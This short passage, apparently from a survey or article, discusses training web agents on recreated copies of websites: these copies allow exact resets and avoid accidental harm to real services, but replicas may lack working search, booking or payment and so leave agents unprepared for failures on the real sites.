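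Copies of real websites allow exact resets and prevent agents from accidentally harming real services. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) gives spam and accidental changes to data as examples of such harm. But a copy can look right and still behave differently from the original. *WebHarbor* warns that replicas may lack working search, booking or payment. If the "book" button always succeeds on the copy but the real site sometimes reports that the room is no longer available, an agent can start from exactly the right page and still be unprepared for a failed booking.
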